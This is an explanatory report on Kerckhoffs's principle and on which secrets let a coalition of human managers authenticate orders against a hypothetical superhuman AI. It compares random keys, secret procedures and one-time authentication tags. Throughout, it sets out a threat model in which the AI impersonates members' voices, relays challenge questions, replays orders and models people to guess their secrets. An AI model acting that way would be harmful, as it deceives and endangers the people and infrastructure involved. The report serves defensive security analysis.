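# Kerckhoffs's principle for coalitions facing a superhuman AI: which secrets can still authenticate people

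## Kerckhoffs's principle and an adversary that can model people

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a security system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users can replace. Cryptographers have applied the principle to ciphers since the nineteenth century, but it also applies to any method people use to recognise one another, with or without a cipher. In this report, the users are a coalition, a group of people who must act together and need to know that a caller or message really comes from one of them. The enemy is an AI far more capable than they are.

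Suppose twenty managers of utilities and laboratories, each in a different city, have agreed that any of them may telephone the others and order them to shut down certain equipment. Obeying a false order can needlessly cut off a city's water, while ignoring a real one leaves dangerous equipment running. Whoever answers a call has to decide whether the caller is one of the group, and the voice is weak evidence because an AI may be producing it.

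### What Kerckhoffs asked for in 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published his article on military ciphers in a French army journal in January and February 1883. By then, the telegraph had changed who needed a cipher. Guillot (2013) explains in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* that ciphers had once protected a single dispatch in a messenger's bag, but now had to protect a whole communication system with many users at several levels of command.

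So Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, began by separating two situations. A few private people who exchange letters for a while can get by with almost any ingenious trick. Army commanders need a method that will serve for an unlimited time. They cannot revise their conventions whenever they like, and they must never carry an object or a paper that would help the enemy to read captured dispatches. The twenty managers are much closer to the commanders than to the letter writers. For such users he set six requirements:

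1. The system must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm.
3. The correspondents must be able to communicate the key and remember it without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must suit the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to work it alone.
6. It must be easy to use, with no mental strain and no long series of rules to observe.

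The second of these is what people now mean by Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of a system, such as the tables, code dictionaries or machines that officers need to apply it, rather than of the key. He argued that if too many people hold the same secret apparatus, any engagement in which one of them fights may expose it, even if no clerk takes bribes. He would have condemned the code dictionary that the French army was using on this ground alone. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Someone with a stolen cipher can write messages in it as well as read them, and the ability to write them is the greater danger for the managers.

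Guillot calls this the most paradoxical of the six requirements because it seems to mean confidentiality without secrecy. In his account, the secret should be the key, since that is the part that is easiest to change after a leak.

As Petitcolas (2023) words the principle in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, designers must consider everything except the keys public knowledge. This does not oblige them to publish any of it. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. The managers may keep their calling rules private, but they must not rely on the adversary's ignorance of those rules. Engineers call such reliance security through obscurity.

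Kerckhoffs was less at ease about the key than his list suggests. Some officers of his day thought a weak cipher was good enough, because an order in the field matters for only three or four hours and the army can change the key at any time. He answered that a besieged commander's report to the relieving army stays sensitive longer, and that an enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every later one under the same key. He wrote that the freedom to change keys was essential, but also a deceptive advantage that nobody should rely on amid the accidents of a long campaign. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a modern reprint, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that everyone remembers the clause about the system falling into enemy hands, but readers often forget the one about replacing the key.

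Gantmann and Akhawe also think that digital systems have made the last three requirements largely irrelevant. This seems right for a telephone that encrypts in the background, but it stops being true once a coalition decides not to trust its telephones and computers and relies instead on human-held secrets, which members keep in memory or in a physical object they carry, with no networked device involved. Security then depends on ease of use again, because a manager must carry out the check herself, possibly at night during an emergency. If the scheme needs ten careful steps, it will fail or she will be tempted to skip some. The telegraph requirement also has a modern counterpart, because whatever the members exchange has to be understood when someone reads it aloud over a bad line.

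### Procedure, key and tag

Kerckhoffs wrote about hiding the content of dispatches. The managers need authentication, which means checking that a message is genuine or that a person is who they claim to be. They may not care who overhears an order to stop a pump, but they care a great deal about who gave it. A scheme can authenticate the order without keeping it secret.

Suppose the members agree that a caller will give her name and the order, then read out a short number, and that the manager who answers will act only if the number is right. The procedure is the rules for who calls whom, what the caller says, and how the other side checks it. The key is a secret value that the members pick from a known set, such as the million numbers from 000000 to 999999, and can replace without changing the rules.

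The caller can combine the key with the wording of the order, using a publicly known calculation, and read out the result, called an authentication tag, instead of the key. If she read out the key itself, anyone listening could attach it to an order of their own. The manager repeats the calculation with her own copy of the key and checks that the tags match. In a well-designed scheme, if someone has changed "pump 4" to "pump 7" along the way, the tags will almost certainly differ, and nobody without the key can compute a valid tag for the altered order.

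### "The enemy knows the system"

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon stated the principle as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to transform a message, one for each possible key, with a probability attached to each key. The enemy knows both the family and the probabilities, so the rightful receiver's only advantage is knowing which key the sender picked. A system with only one possible key therefore gives no secrecy, and the keys that the members might have picked protect them as much as the one they did pick.

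Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied in part that one can treat uncertainty about the method as part of the key and assign each possible method a probability. He added that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to discover any system eventually.

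When people choose their own secrets, the important part of Shannon's assumption is that the enemy knows how likely each key is. If the managers draw a six-digit key with ten-sided dice, every number has a one-in-a-million chance, and knowing this doesn't help the enemy. But a manager who makes up a number is more likely to pick a birthday, an anniversary or a neat pattern, and Shannon's enemy knows how much more likely. How she chooses is part of the system, so by Kerckhoffs's principle she should assume that the enemy knows it.

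Shannon saw that this raises the question of how anyone could establish whether an enemy's estimates of such probabilities are correct. He thought the difficulty mostly harmless in practice, since only extreme errors in the probabilities have much effect on the quantities that interested him. I would not assume the same for a secret that comes from a person's own head. The gap between a stranger's estimate of what she will choose and the estimate of an AI that has studied her for years could be large enough to count as an extreme error.

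### What the adversary can do

The adversary has four powers. They are worth keeping apart, because a scheme can withstand one and fail against another.

- It knows the procedures, including the way the members pick their keys.
- It controls the channel. It can listen to any call, block it, delay it, alter it, replay it, or place a call of its own in a member's voice.
- It predicts each member from data: messages, recordings, purchases, photographs, published work. From these it can rank what a given manager would probably choose or say.
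- It computes far more than people can, so the members gain nothing from a calculation that would merely take a human team too long.

Kerckhoffs and Shannon already assumed that the enemy knows the procedures. Computer science has a standard model for an enemy who controls the channel, the Dolev-Yao model. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) studies networks in which every user has a public method for locking messages addressed to them and a private method for unlocking them. Such systems are usually secure against an eavesdropper who only listens. The paper considers an active saboteur, who can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any user as a legitimate user, and receive messages from other users.

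In one of their examples, this saboteur reads a message without breaking any cipher. Ann sends Bob a text encrypted for Bob, with her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by sending the same text back, encrypted for whoever the outside names as the sender. The saboteur intercepts Ann's message, replaces her name with his own and passes it on. Bob then returns the text encrypted for the saboteur, who decrypts it. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part repairs the procedure. Wrapping the text in a further layer of encryption makes the repaired procedure breakable again, though it looks like an improvement. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) likewise warned that a saboteur might read protected messages through complex manipulations without cracking the cryptography.

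The adversary can telephone one manager in the voice of a second, and the second in the voice of the first. When the first asks a security question, the adversary puts the same question to the second and relays the answer. Both managers hear correct answers without the adversary having to guess any. The adversary can also replay a recorded order. If the authentication tag depends only on the key and the words "stop pump 4", yesterday's genuine order will pass the check again today, so the order has to include something like a date or a serial number.

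This intruder became the basic one for [virtually all later work](#) on such protocols.

 

O'Reilly's *The Dolev-Yao model*, a section of a textbook on protocol analysis, describes the Dolev-Yao attacker as limited only by the cryptography. The managers' adversary is stronger in that respect. Dolev and Yao assumed that nobody can break the ciphers and that only the owner of a private key knows it. An AI with enormous computing power puts the first assumption in doubt for any cipher that depends on a problem being hard to solve. Shannon had already examined the extreme case, an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. An AI that can predict people puts the second assumption in doubt, since it may work out a secret that its owner never disclosed.

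Predicting people is also an old codebreaking technique. In the second half of his article, Kerckhoffs advised codebreakers to consider the likely subject of a message and the style that suits the relation between the correspondents. He pointed out that the letters "ez" hardly ever occur between French people who address each other as *tu*, whereas most field orders to subordinates begin with *vous* or *le*. His worked example was an enciphered telegram from London to the Havas news agency about the military situation in Egypt. Before deciphering any of it, he listed what a journalist would probably mention, including Wolseley, Suez, Ismaïlia and the canal. Using that list and a count of repeated letters, he recovered an opening in which General Wolseley telegraphs from Ismaïlia. The managers have to worry about an adversary that uses the same kind of reasoning, with far more data, to predict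 the key rather than the message.

### What the adversary cannot do

The adversary cannot read minds. If a manager has never spoken, typed or written down a secret within reach of a device, the adversary has to infer it from other things it knows about her. It also cannot sense every room, so the members can find a place to talk, roll dice or copy out a list unobserved. However much computing power it has, it cannot calculate how unobserved dice fell. None of the twenty is working for it at the outset.

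Internet engineers draw a similar boundary. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, assumes that the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel but has not compromised the machines at either end. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko, 2020) quotes the guide's reason, which is that protection is "extraordinarily difficult" once an attacker has compromised one of the ends. In the managers' case, the ends are the people, the rooms they talk in and the paper in their wallets.

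Which secrets can protect a coalition depends on what we assume the adversary can observe and predict. Even the best random key is worthless if the adversary has a microphone in the room where the members agree on it, while the name of a childhood pet might do well enough against an adversary that can't predict people.

This adversary is hypothetical, as no known AI system has all four powers in full. Following Shannon, we assume it because a scheme that holds against it will also hold against weaker callers with the same kinds of access. But a secret that this adversary would guess may still stop an ordinary fraudster.

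### Why the key becomes the difficult part

In 1883, the difficult requirement was that a cipher be undecipherable. Kerckhoffs told of an enciphered dispatch that reached the War Ministry on a Sunday, when the official who handled ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer deciphered it within hours. Strong ciphers are now expected, and designers routinely assume that the enemy knows the method. The difficult requirement now is that people be able to remember the key and change it at will, because what makes a key easy to remember can also make it easy to predict.

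Kerckhoffs's own examples show how knowledge of people can narrow the search for a key. To turn a word into a numerical key, he numbered its letters in alphabetical order, so that Champigny became 241685379. Nine digits can be arranged in 362,880 orders. But Champigny was a battlefield of the Franco-Prussian War, and another of his sample keys was Orléans, where the armies had also fought. A codebreaker who expected a French officer to choose a place name with military associations would have far fewer candidates to try. These were teaching examples, not recommendations, but they are what came to mind when a careful author needed a key. The key to the Egyptian telegram, under one common cipher table, was *degel*, the French for "thaw" without its accent. Kerckhoffs noted that such a dispatch is consistent with twenty-six different keys, unless one assumes that the key must be a French word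 or mean something. That assumption about people would have removed most of the remaining doubt.

Suppose one of the managers proposes the name of the lake where she learned to sail. She will never forget it, and a stranger would have to consider every lake on the map. The adversary has her photographs, her brother's posts and a talk in which she mentioned childhood summers in the north. If these narrow the choice to fifty equally likely lakes, a single guess succeeds one time in fifty. A designer who had assumed the name was as hard to guess as a random six-digit number would have underestimated that chance by a factor of 20,000. Cryptographers measure this kind of predictability as min-entropy, which depends on what the guesser knows as well as on the secret.

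If someone generates the key by rolling dice, a model of that person doesn't help the adversary guess it, but the key is hard to remember, and twenty people have to remember it. Changing it is even harder. The members can't tell one another a new key over a telephone line that the adversary controls unless they already share another secret that protects the call. Without one, they have to meet, or send someone they trust from city to city, each time they replace the key.

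## Secret keys compared with secret procedures

Replacing a key may mean sending someone to twenty cities, so a coalition will be tempted by secrets that are easier to set up. For example, the managers could secretly agree that a genuine caller always mentions the weather before giving an order. Nobody has to roll dice or carry a list, and an outsider who doesn't know the rule will probably break it. But Kerckhoffs warned against relying on secret procedures like this one. The arguments against such procedures come mostly from computing, and not all of them apply to twenty people on the telephone.

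### Telling a key from a procedure

It isn't always obvious whether a secret is a key or a procedure. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) starts with a house lock, which should keep out a thief who knows how it works but doesn't have the key. He then asks why keys and programs should differ inside a computer, where both are strings of bits. His answer is that hidden data only has to stay hidden, whereas a hidden program has to stay hidden and still run, which is much harder and, for some programs, provably impossible. Human rules have the same weakness. The weather rule works only if callers follow it, and anyone on the line can hear them do so.

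To separate keys from procedures, the managers can write out the whole scheme as if for the adversary. They leave blank only what they could replace at random that same night without teaching anyone anything new. The contents of the blanks are the key, and the rest is procedure. The members must also be able to list the possible values for each blank, since otherwise they cannot choose among them at random.

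The weather rule has no blank, so all of it is procedure. The members could change it to "the caller first mentions ____" and draw the missing topic from a published list of a thousand. An adversary that has read the rule and the list would still have only one chance in a thousand of naming the topic on its first attempt. But anyone listening to a genuine call will hear the topic, so the members must discard it after one use.

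### The argument for keys

The usual argument for relying on keys has four premises: everyone who uses a procedure knows it, anyone who watches it in use can learn it, replacing it takes a lot of work, and nobody can measure how much protection its secrecy provides. Keys do better on each count, but sometimes only under conditions that people seldom state.

All twenty managers must know a secret calling rule, so one careless manager can expose it for everybody. A key shared by all twenty has the same weakness. Keys are safer when each pair of managers has its own. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so a manager who loses her papers exposes only the 19 keys she shares with the others, and the other 171 stay secret. Drawing 190 random numbers to use as keys takes an evening. Each pair could in principle use a private procedure instead, but someone would have to invent 190 of them, and every manager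 would have to remember 19 without mixing them up.

An eavesdropper can learn a secret procedure by observing it in use, and needs only a handful of recordings to notice that real orders follow a remark about the weather. A secret key also leaks if callers read it aloud, but they can prevent this by sending an authentication tag computed from the key, a protection that isn't available for a rule about how to behave.

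Some procedures are harder to observe. Swire's draft article *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) contrasts a pit covered with leaves with a hidden camera. Once a trespasser has fallen into the pit, his companions know where it is, but they can walk past the camera many times and learn nothing. A manager who quietly looks at a pressure gauge before obeying an order is using something like the camera, since the caller hears nothing unusual. But her check affects whether the pump stops, so an adversary that can see the pump will gradually learn about the check.

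The third premise is that keys are easier to replace than procedures. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that people can easily use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one gets out, but can hardly keep changing the algorithm. Twenty managers who have to unlearn one procedure and learn another will make mistakes for weeks. They can replace a key within minutes, but only if they took spares home from their last meeting, such as a sheet of fifty numbers from which they cross out the first. They could also prepare ten spare procedures and number them, but then they might as well publish all ten, because the secret that protects them is which one is in force. By the test above, that secret is a key with ten possible values.

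The last premise is that the difficulty of guessing a random key can be measured. A six-digit number drawn with dice gives the adversary one chance in a million per guess, however clever it is. Nobody can calculate comparable odds for the weather rule, because nobody can list the rules that the managers might have adopted instead. CITP also cites the measurable difficulty of guessing a random key as a reason to prefer keys. This advantage disappears if a manager makes up the number herself. Even with a random key, the odds set only an upper limit on the strength of the scheme, because a badly designed procedure can reveal the key to someone who never guesses.

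### Guessing a procedure by modelling its authors

The argument so far holds against any competent enemy. It gains another premise when the adversary can model people, because that adversary can also model the people who designed the procedure.

Suppose the managers spend an evening inventing a secret way to recognise one another. The adversary wasn't in the room, but it has years of their email and knows which spy novels they have read and what groups like theirs usually invent. It simulates the meeting many thousands of times and ranks the resulting procedures. If its top guess has a one in forty chance of being right, the procedure provides about 5.3 bits of secrecy, compared with almost 20 for the six-digit number. In Shannon's terms, uncertainty about the method is part of the key, so the managers have in effect made up a key without knowing how likely the adversary is to guess it.

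The adversary may be able to pass without knowing which procedure the managers use. Each guess at a random key tests only one value, but the same behavior on a phone call can satisfy many procedures. Suppose the managers use one of forty equally likely schemes, and ten of these accept a caller who refuses the first question. A caller who refuses it then has a one in four chance of passing.

How well any AI could do this is an open empirical question, and the figures above are only illustrations. People can invent a great many procedures, and a model with detailed information about the managers might still assign a low probability to the one they chose. Keeping the procedure secret could then add a lot of security. But the managers would have no way to know whether it did, and the adversary could estimate this better than they could.

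Cryptographers already assume an attacker with far more skill than it takes to reconstruct the likely ideas of twenty people. Pavlovic observes that modern cryptography limits the attacker's computing power but tacitly treats him as "an omnipotent programmer", who will find any feasible attack that exists.

### How Crypto-1 became known

Crypto-1 was the secret cipher in the Mifare Classic, a contactless card used for transport tickets and for entry to many buildings. Each card also held secret 48-bit keys, so the system had both kinds of secret. The cipher seemed well hidden because it had no known software version to take apart. Nohl, Evans and colleagues write in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that people commonly thought it too expensive to recover a design from the hardware alone.

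Reverse-engineering the chip turned out to be affordable. Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented their work in December 2007 at a congress of the Chaos Computer Club (2007), a German hackers' association. They photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuit from the pictures. The chip contained several thousand logic gates but only about seventy types, so software could do much of the work of identifying them. Nohl and Plötz checked the result by recording traffic between cards and readers.

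In March 2008, a group at Radboud University in Nijmegen also recovered the cipher, according to the timeline in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008). They did it by studying how cards and readers communicate, without slicing up a chip. Two teams had therefore found different ways to recover the cipher within about three months, which shows that a secret design can leak through use as well as through a captured copy.

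Once the cipher was no longer secret, the keys were exposed too. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* explains that the Nijmegen group could compute all the keys involved from one intercepted exchange between a card and a reader. The group demonstrated the attack on their own building's entry system. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a court to forbid publication and lost in July 2008. By then other researchers had found a method that took [twelve seconds](#) per key.

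*New Attack on Crypto-1* (UVA Security Research Group, 2008) describes that method, which works on radio traffic an eavesdropper can pick up from metres away.

The Dutch government was planning a national ticketing system around the card. A report for the government, published on 29 February 2008, accepted that the cipher was weak but judged that systems would probably stay secure for another two years, according to Nohl's *Cryptanalysis of Crypto-1*. The twelve-second attack appeared on 15 April, less than seven weeks later.

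Secrecy had hidden more than one fault. Nohl (2008) said in a talk that once the cipher was known, a cluster of special-purpose chips costing $100,000 could try every 48-bit key in fifty minutes. Some attacks also exploited predictable random numbers. Outside reviewers could have pointed out these faults before anyone installed the cards. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run and that the lack of peer review does harm later.

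The copy protection on DVDs failed in a similar way. Every disc had to carry the key needed to play it, so the protection depended on hiding where the key was and how players used it. Programmers reverse-engineered the system to play discs on Linux. Pavlovic adds that the cipher was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by brute force within 18 seconds.

Both cases involve mass-produced objects that anyone could buy and dismantle, but nobody can buy a copy of the managers' calling rule. The cases are good evidence that designers overestimate how long a design will stay secret, and weaker evidence about how fast an adversary could learn a rule that exists only in twenty people's memories.

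### When hiding a design helps

There are serious arguments for keeping methods secret. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, contrasts the programmers' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime slogan that loose lips sink ships. He asks how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Publishing the flaws of popular software helps defenders greatly, because many strangers have to install the repair. An army gains little from publishing its flaws, because it can send the repair down the chain of command to people it already recognises.

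A coalition of twenty looks more like the army because it has no crowd of unknown users to warn, so by Swire's reasoning it should keep its methods private. But his military case assumes that the defenders already have strong authentication, which the managers are still trying to achieve. If a secret procedure is what makes their internal channels safe, they cannot rely on those channels to repair it.

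Swire's better argument concerns the first attack. The hidden pit works on a trespasser who has never seen it, but it stops working when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Calls take the adversary almost no effort. It can call a manager in a colleague's voice about a routine matter, note what she asks, and immediately use what it learns in calls to the other nineteen members. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack objected that defenders will tend to misjudge how much an attacker learns each time, and imagined them saying "that'll take them weeks to figure out". Swire agreed in reply that the amount is often hard to estimate, and it must be harder still when the attacker is more capable than anyone making the estimate.

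Swire also suggests that a defender can make every attack a first attack by filling in some pits between visits and digging others in unpredictable places, so that even a perfect map of last week's pits is useless. This is a good defence, but by the test above the positions of the pits are a key, because the defender draws them from a known set of places and can redraw them without changing anything else. The defence works even if the trespasser knows all about the digging policy.

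He writes in the 2001 draft that if mathematicians learned to break the standard ciphers, hiding and deception would matter more, because no fundamentally strong method would be left. This possibility is relevant to an adversary with enormous computing power. It would support secret procedures if all strong methods depended on hard mathematical problems, but some authentication tags resist forgery however much the adversary can compute.

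Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, challenges the opposite assumption, that openness must favour the defence. In his model, testers remove bugs from a large system, and after *t* hours of testing the remaining failure rate is roughly *K/t*, where *K* reflects the initial quality of the code. Hiding the design makes every bug λ times harder to find, which reduces an attacker's chance of finding one by a factor of λ. But it also hinders the defenders' testers, who complete only *t*/λ hours of effective testing and leave more bugs behind. The two effects cancel, so hiding the design makes no difference. Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, complained that people had read this as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

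The cancellation requires secrecy to slow both sides equally, which it probably wouldn't do for the managers. Keeping the procedure secret would stop every friendly expert from examining it but would barely delay an adversary that can reconstruct it. Anderson also shows that a large number of bugs can favour the attacker. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker will find some bug in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of having found that particular bug. A coalition should therefore want a procedure with very few places where a flaw could occur, and the best candidate is a short one that others have already examined.

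A recent model in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) supports openness. In the model, honest and malicious hackers choose which systems to examine. Closed systems take more effort to examine, and malicious hackers are more willing to make that effort because they usually gain more from finding a flaw. If enough hackers take part, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

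This result depends on honest outsiders taking an interest. If twenty managers publish a home-made calling rule, the adversary may be the only one who reads it, so they do better to adopt a widely used procedure. The model also assumes that honest and malicious hackers have the same spread of skill. Each hacker's chance of finding the flaw first is her weight, which rises with skill, divided by the total weight of everyone searching. Five reviewers with a weight of 1 each, against an adversary with a weight of 95, would find the flaw first only one time in twenty. Against such an adversary, review helps mainly if it finishes before the coalition starts to depend on the procedure.

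Pavlovic defends obscurity most directly. He proposes that a system might be safe because an attack on it, though easy to run, is very hard to think of. He calls this difficulty logical complexity and defines it, roughly, as the time a computer needs to derive the attack from a description of the system. His extreme example is a system that nobody could break without also proving a famous unsolved conjecture in computer science. The idea is attractive against human attackers, but since he measures the difficulty in computing time, it gives no lasting protection from an adversary with plenty of computing time.

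He also treats security as a game in which each side studies the other's habits and the defender can lure the attacker into revealing himself. In his toy version, the defender eventually wins because the attacker takes every bait. An adversary that models the managers would expect bait, and it is much better informed in this game than they are.

Secret procedures still have some advantages. A new procedure may delay an attacker, and a rule that members invent in the morning and use once that afternoon may well succeed. A caller who gets a check wrong may also alert the whole coalition. Secret keys offer both advantages at least as well. Someone guessing a random six-digit number will almost certainly fail and reveal himself, while someone guessing a procedure may succeed on the first attempt, or make a mistake that members attribute to tiredness or a bad line.

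### Trick questions, slang, meeting places and call rules

People who distrust their telephones tend to think of a few particular tricks, and most of them mix key and procedure.

A manager might test a caller by asking how his sister's broken leg is healing, when the sister has no broken leg. A genuine colleague will be puzzled, but an impostor may play along. The test relies on a secret procedure and on facts about the sister, which the adversary may well know. It works through surprise, so an adversary that expects trick questions can pass by sounding puzzled. A secret list of random words works better. The two managers each keep a copy of the same numbered sheet of words, drawn by lot from a published list of a thousand, and one asks the other for the word on line 47. This is a simple challenge and response, in which the question can be public because the answer is the key. Neither test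 stops an adversary that relays the question to the real colleague and repeats the reply.

Private slang resembles a secret key. If the members call pump 4 "the kettle", the procedure is to replace names with other words, and the key is the table of replacements. Anyone who knows the members' old jokes can predict slang that grows out of them. Drawing the words at random from a published list prevents this, but the adversary can still learn what "the kettle" means by hearing it and then seeing pump 4 stop. Each word is therefore good for only one order, so the members need a supply of them.

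In the rule "if the telephones fail, meet at noon at ____", the secret place is the key and the rest is procedure. CITP classes a troopship's route as an algorithm and says that its owners cannot turn this secret into a key. That seems too strict, since a navigator could draw one of a dozen safe routes by lot. For both routes and meeting places, though, the list is short and the adversary can watch several entries at once. A random choice among sixty-four suitable places gives 6 bits, and much less if the adversary has cameras at half of them. Choosing at random is still better than picking the boathouse that everyone would think of, but knowing the place is poor proof of membership.

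Finally, the managers might have a secret rule for choosing whom to call, for instance that whoever receives an order must confirm it with the next member in order of birthday. The adversary can work out the rule from a few call records and prepare to impersonate the right person. The managers don't need a shared secret to choose whom to call. The manager who receives the order can then draw one of the other eighteen names from a hat, and the adversary can't predict the draw however well it models her. An ordinary fraudster would struggle to prepare to impersonate all eighteen, but an adversary that controls every line and can imitate every voice can already do so. The person she reaches must therefore also hold a key.

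## Authenticating a message with a key against unlimited computing power

Two managers who share a key can stop the adversary from forging an order, even if it hears everything they say on a call and can analyse it for as long as it likes. The key is two random numbers, and the method, which can be public, takes one multiplication and one addition.

### A tag from one multiplication and one addition

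Suppose the managers publish a list of 101 possible orders, numbered from 0 to 100, on which order 12 means "stop pump 4" and order 20 means "open the main valve". They do all their sums modulo 101, which means that they divide each result by 101 and keep only the remainder. Two of them, Ruth and Daniel, have met in private and drawn two secret numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. To send order *m*, Ruth calculates the tag

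*t* = *a·m* + *b* (mod 101)

and reads out both *m* and *t*. If *a* is 37 and *b* is 58, order 12 gives 37 × 12 + 58 = 502. Dividing 502 by 101 leaves 98, so she says "order 12, tag 98". Daniel does the same sum with his own copy of the key and acts only if he also gets 98.

Suppose the adversary cuts Ruth off before Daniel hears her, and wants to replace order 12 with order 20. It knows the formula, the prime, the list, and that order 12 has the tag 98. For each value of *a*, exactly one value of *b* fits. If *a* is 0, *b* is 98; if *a* is 1, *b* is 86; and so on. This leaves 101 of the original 10,201 keys, all equally likely because the draw made every pair equally likely.

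The correct tag for order 20 is 98 + 8*a* (mod 101), because each step up the list adds another *a*. Each of the 101 possible values of *a* gives a different tag. If two values gave the same tag, 101 would have to divide 8 times the difference between them, which is impossible because 101 is prime and larger than both factors. So each tag is correct under exactly one of the remaining keys, and any tag the adversary tries has a 1 in 101 chance of being correct. By the same reasoning, for any prime *p* and any two orders numbered below *p*, the adversary's chance is 1/*p*. An adversary that has not yet heard a tag does no better, since *b* alone makes every tag equally likely.

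This security doesn't depend on how much computing power the adversary has, so cryptographers call it information-theoretic. The adversary can list all 10,201 keys and cross out the impossible ones, but no further calculation can reveal which of the remaining 101 is correct. A model of Ruth doesn't help either, because she didn't choose *a* or *b*. Even if the adversary predicts that she will send order 12, or tricks her into sending it, its chance of forging order 20 stays the same.

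Maurer (1997) points out in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* that a key can make a message perfectly secret but never perfectly authentic, because a forger always has some chance of guessing the key.

Gilbert, MacWilliams and Sloane founded this branch of the subject in 1974 with *Codes Which Detect Deception*. They proved that if there are *K* possible keys, someone who swaps one message for another can always succeed with probability at least 1/√*K*. Ruth and Daniel have 10,201 possible keys, which is 101², so no other scheme with as few keys could protect them better. The key can be pictured as a straight line on a grid, with the orders along the bottom and the tags up the side. An order and its tag give the adversary one point on the line. Many lines pass through that point, and each crosses the column for order 20 at a different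 height.

Gustavus Simmons proved a related bound in the 1980s. A forger's chance of getting a first message accepted is at least 2 to the power of minus *I*, where *I* is the number of bits that a genuine message and its tag reveal about the key. A tag that revealed nothing about the key would therefore give no protection. In the example, Ruth's call reveals half of the key's 13.3 or so bits of unpredictability, and the other half protect order 12 from alteration.

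### Using a key twice

If Ruth later sends order 20 with the same key, she gets 37 × 20 + 58 = 798, which leaves 91. The adversary now has two equations:

12*a* + *b* = 98 (mod 101)

20*a* + *b* = 91 (mod 101)

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 8*a* = −7, which is 94 modulo 101. Since 8 × 38 = 304 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, multiplying by 38 undoes multiplying by 8. So *a* is the remainder of 94 × 38 = 3,572, which is 37, and *b* is the remainder of 98 − 37 × 12, which is 58. Because two points on the grid determine a line, the adversary now has the whole key and can tag any order on the list. Finding the key took only a pocket calculator.

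Ruth and Daniel could reuse a key without either being careless. If they share a numbered sheet of keys and each happens to call the other with a different order, both may take the next unused line. They should set aside separate lines for orders in each direction.

Wegman and Carter showed in 1981 how to use fewer random numbers. Ruth and Daniel can keep the same *a* for a whole series of orders if they use a new *b* each time. A fresh *b* makes every tag equally likely whatever *a* is, so the tags reveal nothing about *a*, and the adversary's chance of successfully altering an order stays at 1/*p*. Each further order then needs one new random number instead of two. But a mistake does more harm, because if they use one *b* for two different orders, the adversary can calculate *a* and then alter any later order it intercepts.

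The method extends to long messages. Ruth can cut a message into *L* numbered blocks, multiply the first by *a*, the second by *a*², the third by *a*³ and so on, then add the results to *b*. A forged message of the same length passes only if *a* solves an equation of degree at most *L*. Such an equation has at most *L* solutions modulo the prime *p*, so the forger's chance is at most *L*/*p*. Renner and Wolf, in *The Exact Price for Unconditionally Secure Asymmetric Cryptography*, use a polynomial in a similar way to check that two people hold the same string. They also note that a short key can authenticate a much longer message, whereas hiding a message takes a key about as long as the message.

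### How large the prime must be

The prime must be larger than the highest message number. Modulo 101, orders 12 and 113 would always have the same tag, so anyone could swap one for the other. The prime must also be large enough that an adversary has almost no chance of guessing a correct tag. A prime of 101 is far too small, because an adversary that keeps telephoning with new guesses will soon guess one.

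Each wrong guess rules out at most one of the remaining values, so the chance of at least one success in *q* attempts is about *q*/*p*. With *p* = 999,983, the largest prime below a million, tags have six digits and a thousand attempts have about a one in a thousand chance of success. To reduce this to one in a million, the managers need a prime near a billion, such as 1,000,000,007. Computers can handle much larger primes, and Poly1305, a tag that protects a lot of web traffic, works modulo 2¹³⁰ − 5. The size needed depends on how many guesses the managers will tolerate, not on the adversary's speed, because the adversary has to submit each guess to a person, who can stop listening after the third wrong tag.

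Multiplying six-digit numbers by hand at three in the morning is the kind of mental strain Kerckhoffs warned against. A manager without a trustworthy calculator could instead compute three separate tags modulo 101, using three independent keys. A forger would have to guess all three tags correctly, which has a 1 in 1,030,301 chance, and none of the manager's sums is harder than 37 × 12 + 58. Each order would need six random numbers instead of two.

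### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is the counterpart for secrecy. Ruth adds a random key to the message and sends only the sum. To hide order 12 with the key 58, she sends 70. The adversary learns nothing from the sum, because every order from 0 to 100 is consistent with 70 under exactly one key. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as unpredictable as the message, so the pad can't be shortened. As with the tag, using the same key twice gives information away.

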